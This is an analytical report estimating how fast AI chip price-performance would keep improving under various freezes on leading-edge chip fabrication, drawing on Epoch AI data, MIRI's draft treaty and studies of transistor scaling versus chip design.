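# Hardware price-performance if leading-edge chip fabrication were frozen

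## What would it mean to freeze leading-edge chip fabrication?

Under a freeze on leading-edge chip fabrication, governments would hold the world's most advanced chip factories at their present level, limit what they make, or close them. No government has adopted such a policy. Its proponents mostly want to slow or halt AI development. Training a large AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips that very few factories can make.

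How well a freeze would work depends partly on how much cheaper computing would get anyway. Smaller transistors are only one reason computing has long been getting cheaper. Engineers can also arrange the same transistors better, move data to them faster, or make the same chip for less money. Some of these improvements would continue under a freeze on factories, and the more they continue, the sooner a cap on AI computing would become less effective.

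Engineers measure a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ a great deal, policy writers often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence.

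Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It counts only the purchase price, not electricity or other running costs. Price-performance can improve even when chip prices rise. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. The residual rate is the yearly improvement in price-performance that continues under a given freeze.

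### From design to finished chip

Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies don't make the chips themselves. They send their designs to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and in nearly every case the fab belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

Inside the fab, machines build circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit the next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times. The finished wafer holds many identical circuits, and cutting it up gives individual pieces of silicon called dies. The die that does the arithmetic is called the logic die.

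Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The most capable machines for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which the most advanced fabs depend on, uses 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. In its annual report for 2025, ASML (2026) put the output of its current standard EUV model at 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. A faster machine can make each chip cheaper without shrinking its transistors, so a freeze worded only to stop transistors from shrinking would still allow this kind of gain.

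A process, or node, is one generation of manufacturing, with its own machines, recipes and design rules. Names like 28 nm and 5 nm once referred to a physical dimension on the chip but no longer do, and the boundaries between generations depend partly on how manufacturers classify their processes. For example, TSMC sells "4 nm" variants, which Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips, but counts them in its 5 nm generation, according to *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, from the German technology news site Heise. A treaty that named a process would therefore have to specify which recipes it covered.

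The logic die also needs fast access to data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Joining the memory to the logic takes advanced packaging, which connects several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI explains, so AI chips cannot easily avoid this step.

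Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of what the four largest Western chip designers spent on components, while logic dies, the most obvious target of a freeze on leading-edge fabs, made up 13–14%. Memory is also made in fabs, and memory makers are buying more EUV machines, so anyone drafting a freeze would have to decide whether it covers memory fabs.

Epoch AI estimates that fabs produce logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If fabs stopped production, new AI chips would therefore keep arriving for around four months. Expanding production takes longer, with more than a year between the delivery of a lithography machine and the sale of chips from the new production line, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*.

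### A supply chain with few owners

A production freeze is conceivable for advanced chips because, unlike many other dangerous technologies, they are made in very few factories. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Scher and colleagues write that, as of 2025, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

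Few companies own fabs because fabs are so expensive. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, whose argument dates largely from around 2012, makes this point. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and Gwern puts TSMC's planned "1 nm" generation for 2028 at more than $32 billion. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nm, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Gwern compares the industry to a bow tie, with many suppliers and designers on one side, many products on the other, and a few fabs in the middle that everything passes through.

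Fabs are also hard to hide and easy to disturb. Gwern describes one that draws 55 to 65 megawatts. In December 2010, a dip in the power supply lasting about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba memory plant, which took two days to recover fully. By one estimate, this cut world output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. On this evidence, secret production on a competitive scale looks very unlikely, at least for the newest processes.

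Closing the advanced fabs would mostly hit products that have nothing to do with AI training, whereas limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging would fall almost entirely on AI chips. Epoch AI converted chip sales into wafers and packages and found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones.

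### Four kinds of freeze

"Freeze" can mean quite different policies, and they leave different routes to cheaper computing open.

| Case | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Process ceiling | Existing advanced fabs keep producing; designers can improve chips, packaging and memory within existing processes | Any newer process |
| Rollback | Production on older processes, including new AI chips for those processes | Advanced fabs, which close |
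| Production stop | Use of AI chips that already exist; production of other chips | All new AI chips |
| Design freeze (an addition to any of the three above) | Existing designs, wherever the other freeze still allows production | Development of better AI chips |

If governments set a process ceiling now, it would be at TSMC's 2 nm process, which has only recently begun to earn the company significant revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3 nm and 28% for 5 nm, according to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (*台積電財報*, 2026). The leading AI chips of 2025 used 5 nm and 3 nm processes, so their designers could still move up at least one generation before reaching the ceiling.

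The ceiling would block TSMC's A14 process, due in volume production in 2028. It would probably also remove much of the reason for TSMC to adopt a higher-resolution form of EUV from 2030, as it plans to. The journalist 张 describes both plans in *台积电法说会* (2026). The ceiling would not limit production volume. TSMC has announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan for 2028, and under a ceiling alone it could open that fab and any number of others like it.

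How much a rollback would close depends on which processes it covers. TSMC (2026) counts 7 nm and newer processes as "advanced" in its quarterly results. They earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a rollback that closed them would end most of the company's business. MIRI's draft uses a much older cutoff for "advanced", 28 nm, but it doesn't close 28 nm fabs and uses the definition mainly to control which chips and machines may go to countries outside the agreement.

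The draft sets the line for advanced chips at 28 nm and defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. Read literally, this means a chip from a 40 nm fab can never be an AI chip, no matter how many are wired together. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this, since their notes ask for monitoring of any sufficiently large cluster that could train or run AI systems.

Under a production stop, unlike the other cases, buyers could get only used chips, so price-performance would no longer describe new hardware they could order. Design work could continue, and if the stop ever ended, fabs could use the design improvements accumulated over several years. This is one reason to freeze AI chip design as well as production.

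### Where the four cases come from

The idea is older than the current AI industry. Between 2009 and 2012, a writer named Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers, arguing that a small team of programmers can work anywhere, while making a chip takes huge investment and many specialists. Berglas modeled the proposal on nuclear fuel controls but later abandoned it, no longer believing that hardware restrictions could work.

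Gwern separately identified the same weak point. Gwern was worried about brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, which would need far more computing power than existed at the time. The essay describes two ways to stop Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards more transistors per chip and cheaper computing. Governments could end all research. Manufacturers would then make existing production somewhat more efficient, but the price falls "would quickly hit an asymptote", a floor that only new discoveries could lower. Governments could instead destroy the fabs and let research continue, but the new knowledge would have little practical use because people would have to make every chip in small, expensive batches.

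In the table's terms, ending all research combines a process ceiling with a design freeze. The claim about the asymptote is plausible for that combination, but Gwern doesn't quantify how far prices would fall first or how long "quickly" is. The claim also doesn't carry over to a process ceiling under which design work continues.

The essay's closest thing to evidence comes from hard drives. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit plants responsible for about a quarter of world production, and Gwern estimated that they set prices back by two years. Prices did not catch up afterward as expected. Gwern had forecast about 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the actual figure was 33. This suggests that lost manufacturing progress can fail to be recovered. However, it is only one case, and the industry was shrinking to three manufacturers in the same years, which Gwern acknowledges may explain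 part of the slowdown.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, the most detailed of these proposals, would let fabs keep operating under monitoring. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared data centre. Production would halt only at plants where this tracking isn't feasible or isn't yet in place, and could restart once the tracking works. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from 2026, sounds stricter, saying that chip facilities would be open to monitoring "or else shut down". The agreement would also let the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap annual AI chip production so that no country can build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

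The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members can sell each other chips by default, but every transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the Council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues sensibly justify this by noting that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can make new ones for many years.

Scher and colleagues did consider a full production stop. In their notes on Article VI, they propose it as the fallback if monitoring turns out to be infeasible or smuggling can't be prevented. In their notes on Article VII, they explain why it isn't their first choice. Shutting down production and destroying existing chips would lengthen the breakout time, the time a rogue developer needs to build superintelligence from scratch, because the developer would have to learn to make chips first. But it would also end the harmless uses of those chips, and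 they think inspectors can track chips well enough that the trade isn't clearly worth it.

Most of the freeze comes from Article VIII, which restricts research. It covers advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips and their components, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. One worry is that a new fabrication method could open a supply chain that nobody is monitoring. Another is that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less power for the same computing, so it is easier to conceal. The article also restricts research on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of ability. Such progress would gradually weaken any limit on hardware even if chips never improved again.

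So the draft most resembles a process ceiling with a design freeze, not a fab shutdown. It also includes an optional cap on volume and separate limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters. The design freeze is conditional, because the agreement's technical body may either ban a line of "restricted" research or only require its researchers to report it and accept monitoring. If the body chose the second option for chip design, better AI chips could keep appearing under supervision, and the residual rate of improvement would be higher than one would expect from the text of Article VIII.

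A blunter proposal from 2026 would dismantle the AI chip supply chain altogether. Governments would buy out the companies, close the advanced fabs, pay people to hand in chips that the authorities had lost track of, and monitor the industry's former specialists to prevent them from starting again elsewhere. This combines a rollback with a production stop and also removes the chips that already exist.

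One argument for a freeze is that consumers would lose little, since phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. A new phone may indeed be little better than one from several years ago, but consumers could lose much more if the fabs that make phone chips closed before anyone had built enough older capacity to replace them. The proposal leaves open whether TSMC would shut down entirely. Delay also makes the plan harder to carry out, because more AI chips would have to be found. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025.

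## How fast does compute per dollar improve today?

From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing speed each year, after inflation. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI made this estimate by fitting an exponential trend to the period's twelve quarters. It is probably the best baseline for judging a freeze, because it is based on what people actually bought. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

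### How Epoch AI calculates it

The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the computing speed of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

price-performance = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100's 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. The chip can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. AI developers have been moving to shorter numbers, which are less precise but take less storage and computation. If Epoch AI counted operations instead of using TPP, each halving of bit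 length would look like a doubling of speed.

In this unit, a dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion in late 2025.

Because the formula divides one total by another, the chips that buyers spend the most on affect the result most. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, far more than any Nvidia chip. But it accounted for only $1.6 billion of about $60 billion in spending in the last quarter of 2025, so it raised the average only slightly.

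### A rise in steps

The 49% annual growth was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation, Blackwell. Chips bought in 2024 were on average 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and the improvement from 2024 to 2025 was 91%. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later. By then growth had slowed. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a rise of only 2% or 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

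Price-performance jumps with each new chip generation, so a fitted trend depends a lot on where it starts and stops. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%, and the whole period contains only one full change of generation. A longer comparison also gives about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective after nine years. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the rate isn't just the result of one unusually good generation.

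Some of the changes in the series don't come from better engineering. In mid-2024, about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and pulled the average down by around 8%. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025, and the average rose as the H20 dropped out. The H100 offered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, although its rated speed was the same. Epoch AI assumes that its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 over that time, and inflation accounts for the rest of the gain. A freeze on fabs wouldn't rule out price cuts like this, though it might change sellers' reasons for making them.

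### Figures from late 2026

The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, still gives 49% a year.

The next improvement will probably come from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a rack of 72 Rubin chips has 3.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of a Blackwell rack, as the journalist 卜淑情 reported. They estimated that each chip costs about $55,000, plus roughly $15,000 for high-bandwidth memory at the prices they forecast for 2027. Epoch AI's price range for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000. On these numbers, Rubin would offer a little over twice as much peak computing per dollar.

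Measured gains look smaller. Nvidia (2026) reported in November that Rubin achieved up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, in a standard set of training tests. If that comparison is chip for chip, a dollar spent on Rubin chips would buy only about 20% more training. This gain may grow, because software for a new chip usually improves after launch.

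### Why other estimates are slower

Older estimates mostly fall between 25% and 40% a year. Rahman (2024) estimated around 30% in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU price performance*, examined 470 models of graphics processing unit (GPU) released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, an increase of about 33% a year.

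The measured rate depends heavily on which chips a study includes. In the 2022 study, compute per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year) for the 26 GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years (26% a year) for the fastest GPUs of their time. Differences in dataset or number format can't explain this gap, because both groups share the same ones.

The number format also matters. A 32-bit measure misses much of what designers have done for AI since the late 2010s. Above all, they added tensor cores, circuits that specialise in the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work and that run fastest with shorter numbers. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip grew by 36% a year at a fixed 16 bits and at a similar rate at 32 bits. Tensor cores and new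 formats added further gains. Chips have also become more expensive, so the rates per dollar should be lower. In *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), Our World in Data tracks price-performance at 32 bits and cautions that modern training usually runs faster than its figures show, because it uses lower precision.

Multiplying by bit width only partly removes the effect of number formats. In Epoch AI's series, a GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. At 8 bits, it is only about 2.5 times as fast, according to figures in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), and it costs around 1.7 times as much, so its performance per dollar is only 1.5 times as high. The difference presumably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, at which the GB300 is disproportionately fast. Scoring the GB300 on its 8-bit speed would lower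 the average for late 2025 by almost a fifth. Whether that would be fairer depends on how much of their work developers can do in 4 bits.

Epoch AI's newer series is weighted by sales, so it counts a new chip only as buyers adopt it, whereas a trend based on release dates counts the chip as soon as it comes out. The periods also differ, and a short period that ends just after a major new chip generation tends to show faster growth. The increase from 33% to 49% therefore doesn't prove that hardware progress has sped up. The newer estimate is well within the 2022 study's interval for machine-learning GPUs, roughly 25% to 57% a year.

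The price of AI itself is falling much faster than any of these rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That figure also reflects better models, better software and competition between AI companies, so it can't serve as a baseline for a hardware freeze.

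### What $1 million buys after five years

At the average price-performance of late 2025, $1 million buys chips with a combined speed of about 88 H100-equivalents. The table shows what the same sum, adjusted for inflation, would buy five years later.

| Yearly improvement | Gain over five years | Bought with $1 million | Cost of the original 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (Epoch AI's estimate) | 7.3 times | about 650 H100-equivalents | $136,000 |
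| 30% | 3.7 times | about 330 H100-equivalents | $269,000 |
| 0% | none | 88 H100-equivalents | $1 million |

A freeze that lowered the rate from 49% to 30% would hardly be noticeable at first. After one year, buyers would get 13% less compute per dollar than without the freeze, and after five years they would get half as much. The uncertainty in the baseline is just as large. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the 650 in the first row becomes 410 or 1,100.

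AI computing could still grow in the bottom row's scenario, because buyers could spend more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If price-performance rose by 49% a year, spending must have grown by roughly 70% a year, although the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

### What the measure leaves out

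Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s, including networking parts, sold for about 38% more than the chips alone. The gap is much wider for Rubin. Bernstein put a full rack at $9.1 million, including about $5 million for the GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory. The rest goes on other memory and storage, networking, cooling and power equipment. A Rubin data centre costs about $47 billion per gigawatt of power once land, buildings and electrical plant are included, and the accelerators are less than 40% of that.

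An older Epoch AI trend did include server costs. Epoch divided the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index instead of a consumer price index. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with the 49% figure.

On Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt data centre would spend about $1.3 billion a year on electricity, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.9 billion a year in depreciation. Electricity would matter more if chips became cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient, which is quite possible under a freeze. If five years of 49% annual improvement in compute per dollar came entirely from cheaper racks, and each operation still needed the same power and floor space, the data centre's yearly cost for the same computing would fall by only about half, instead of by 86%. (This somewhat understates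 the fall, because Bernstein writes off everything over six years, which is too short for buildings.) An earlier analysis of more than 4,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI cites, found that energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt, doubled only every three to four years.

The prices are also rough. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list for most of its AI chips. Its chief executive said that it had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's revenue estimates imply a price closer to $30,000. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their suppliers. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Google has begun selling its chips to other companies, and Epoch AI plans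 to include what those customers pay in *AI Chip Sales*. This could make Google's chips appear to become worse value even if only the buyer has changed.

The biggest omission from peak FLOP/s per dollar is probably how much of a chip's peak speed anyone can use. Memory and the connections between chips often limit a system long before its arithmetic does, especially in inference, the running of a trained model. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that accounts for both. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. Connecting the same silicon in groups of 72 instead of eight nearly doubled the capacity per chip. Li also found that inference capacity grew 4.6 times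 in one year, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). So peak FLOP/s per dollar greatly understates recent progress for this kind of work, while it seems to overstate progress for training on Rubin.

Even when one machine runs one model, its speed depends on how many requests it serves at once. In a November 2026 benchmark, a Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once produced about 49,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second in total, or 32 per user. With five requests at once, it produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per user.

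Owners can also get much more out of chips they already have. WEKA, a data-storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran coding agents on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. On the standard setup, 60% of input processing was spent on text the system had already processed earlier in the session. When they added shared storage to keep those earlier results, output per GPU-hour rose 3.7-fold. WEKA has an interest in showing that storage helps, and agents that reread long histories are a favourable case. Still, the gain equals about five years of 30% annual improvement, and it required no new AI chips.

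## How much of past improvement came from smaller transistors?

New fabrication processes probably account for between an eighth and a half of the past improvement in AI chips, depending on how one divides the credit between transistors and chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributes only a factor of 2.5 in a thousandfold gain to new processes. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University found that most of the gains in specialised chips came from more and better transistors. Nvidia's latest big gain in price-performance came with almost no change in process.

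### What a new process provides

A new process traditionally fit more transistors into the same area, reduced the energy used per operation, and made the transistors switch faster. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage. Under the scaling rules that Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues set out in 1974, capacitance and voltage both fell in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. A transistor 30% smaller in each direction therefore needed about 66% less energy to switch. Designers could fit twice as many into the same area and run them faster without using more power.

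Voltage stopped falling at that rate in the mid-2000s, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak too much current. At a constant voltage, the same shrink saves only 30% of the energy. Heat then became a limit, as Merritt explains in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimated that an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nm, or about 300 times if the large chip had to stay under 800 watts.

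The other two benefits are now shrinking as well. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that the step from 12 nm to 7 nm cut a circuit's area by 60%, its power by 39% and its delay by 26%. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm cut area by 36% and delay by 12%, and left power unchanged. Cost per transistor barely fell. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled the next eight generations and found that chips would need at least 78 times as much area to keep improving at their past rate. Designers would therefore lose much less from a freeze on fabrication today than they would have from one twenty years ago.

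AI software also can't use all of the extra speed. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into the share limited by arithmetic (r_c), the share limited by memory bandwidth (r_b) and the share limited by short delays (r_l). Each share speeds up by its own factor s:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

For large language models, the shares are about 64%, 26% and 10%. If memory bandwidth stayed the same, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast but the whole program at most 2.9 times as fast. Under the same assumption, moving from 7 nm to 3 nm would make the program only 1.45 times as fast. In practice, designers usually pair a new process with faster memory, which lets them use more of the arithmetic capacity, so the model probably understates the contribution of the process.

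### Dally's thousandfold gain

In the 2023 conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally compared the peak inference speed of Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, with that of the H100. The K20X reached 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 4,000 trillion, 1,015 times as many. Dally attributed the gain to four sources. Because their factors multiply, the table gives each source's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

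| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| New processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% |

Shorter number formats bring gains because a chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. The energy needed therefore grows with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 cuts it by a factor of 16.

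Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a simple multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, takes only 1.5. Nvidia's tensor cores carry out 128 operations with one instruction, which uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for the overhead. On these figures, the energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. Dally calculated these figures for a single 45 nm process, so the saving doesn't depend on smaller transistors.

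Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's chips can run twice as fast if two of every four weights in a model are zero. Many models don't meet this condition, and Epoch AI leaves the doubling out of its price-performance figures.

The factors multiply to almost exactly the right total, but that is weak evidence that the breakdown is right. The H100 draws 700 watts, while the K40, a close relative of the K20X, drew 235. Tripling a chip's power lets it do more work without becoming more efficient, yet Dally's list has no entry for power. The factor of 16 for number formats is also a saving in energy, not a measured gain in speed. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it. Some of the gain Dally credits to number formats must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably including the larger number of transistors.

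Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and reports a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. The factor for number formats rises to 32 and the factor for process to 3, and a larger silicon area adds a new factor of 2. Together with the unchanged factors, these multiply to 4,800. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold over the same period, so about a factor of four came from higher power per chip.

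Performance without sparsity improved only about 126-fold from the K20X to the H100 on Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies speed by bit length. Dally's factor of 2.5 for process then accounts for 19% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff approached the question from the other side. They built a model of what a chip should be capable of given its process, size, clock speed and power limit, using the datasheets of 1,612 central processors and 1,001 GPUs. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement that the model predicted:

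specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

A return of 1 means designers used their transistors no better than before. For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold in less than four years. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and better design a factor of only 1.7. The best video-decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the oldest one but had about 36 times as many transistors, and its return was below 1. Across several GPU generations, from 65 nm to 16 nm, frame rates in video games rose by a factor of 13 to 16, while the return rose by a factor of at most 1.6.

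Neural networks were an exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied image-recognition networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after purchase. Nearly all the work dated from 2015 to 2018 and used 28 nm or 20 nm chips. Speed on one network rose about 24-fold, and the return rose up to 6-fold. The fastest designs didn't have the best returns, since they were faster mainly because they used more of the chip.

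"The Accelerator Wall: Limits of Chip Specialization" concluded that specialised chips will stop improving soon after transistors do, since there are only so many good ways to map a problem onto a fixed number of transistors. It projected that at 5 nm, which it took to be the last process, neural networks on FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as the best existing designs. The projection looks too pessimistic for AI chips in general. From Nvidia's V100 in 2017 to the H100, speed times bit length rose about eightfold, without counting sparsity. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia's chips aren't FPGAs and the H100 uses more than twice as much power as the V100.

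Fuchs and Wentzlaff make an argument that is harder to dismiss on the blog Computer Architecture Today, where they point out that designers can make each optimisation only once. This limit also applies to Dally's two largest factors. Once nearly all of an instruction's energy goes into arithmetic, a more complex instruction can save very little, and numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

### Why the two accounts disagree

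The studies differ partly because they examine different workloads. Games need fairly precise arithmetic, so they can't use 8-bit numbers, and Bitcoin mining requires one fixed calculation. Neural networks tolerate imprecision, and until the mid-2010s they ran on chips that Nvidia had designed for graphics and scientific computing, so designers had much more inefficiency to remove.

The larger difference is in how they count extra transistors. In a transcript of the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally measures the contribution of process by performance per watt. A denser chip that does twice the work for twice the power gains nothing on this measure, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff count the doubling as a physical gain. A tensor core's improvement can be credited to either design or smaller transistors, because it saves energy by performing many operations at once but needs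 enough transistors to perform them.

Two of Nvidia's own chips show how much this matters. According to Nvidia (2017), the K40, on a 28 nm process, had 7.1 billion transistors and a peak of 5 trillion operations per second. The V100, at 12 nm, had 21.1 billion transistors and a peak of 125 trillion with its tensor cores. That 25-fold gain divides as follows:

- 2.0 from fitting more transistors into each square millimetre
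- 1.5 from a larger die
- 1.75 from a faster clock
- 4.8 from everything else, mainly tensor cores and 16-bit numbers

If we attribute all of the improvement in density and clock speed to the process, it contributed a factor of 3.5, or 39% of the overall gain in logarithmic terms. Adjusting for the shorter number formats raises the share to about half. This is close to an upper limit, because clock speed also depends on design. Dally's estimate of 13% is close to a lower limit, because it counts the extra transistors only if they save power.

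Dally's way of counting seems closer to the right one for a process ceiling, although designers could still use more transistors by making larger chips or joining several together. They would have to pay for the extra silicon and power, whereas a new process used to provide many of the extra transistors cheaply.

### When the process stood still

Nvidia compared two of its graphics cards designed for the same 28 nm process, the GTX 680 of 2012 (Kepler generation) and the GTX 980 of 2014 (Maxwell generation). The newer card's peak speed was 49% higher, but its die was 35% larger, so speed per square millimetre rose by only 10%. Power fell from 195 to 165 watts.

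Peak speed understates Maxwell's gains, because Nvidia also changed how the chip schedules its work and quadrupled one of its on-chip memories. Nvidia said each core delivered 40% more performance, which would make the GTX 980, with a third more cores, nearly 1.9 times as fast. AnandTech's *Maxwell 2 Architecture*, an independent review, put the advantage at 50% or more, and AnandTech's *Short Bytes* confirmed Nvidia's claim of twice the performance per watt.

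TechPowerUp reported that the new card cost $549, while the GTX 680 had launched at $499. Before adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar therefore rose 13% to 24% a year over the two and a half years. Neither the fabrication process nor the number format changed, so this is a useful estimate of the rate of improvement that would remain from better design alone.

Maxwell also shows one way designers make room on a chip. In the data-centre versions, Nvidia cut the number of 64-bit arithmetic units from 960 to 96. Peak 32-bit speed rose by 35% on a die only 9% larger, but 64-bit speed, which some scientists needed, fell by almost nine-tenths.

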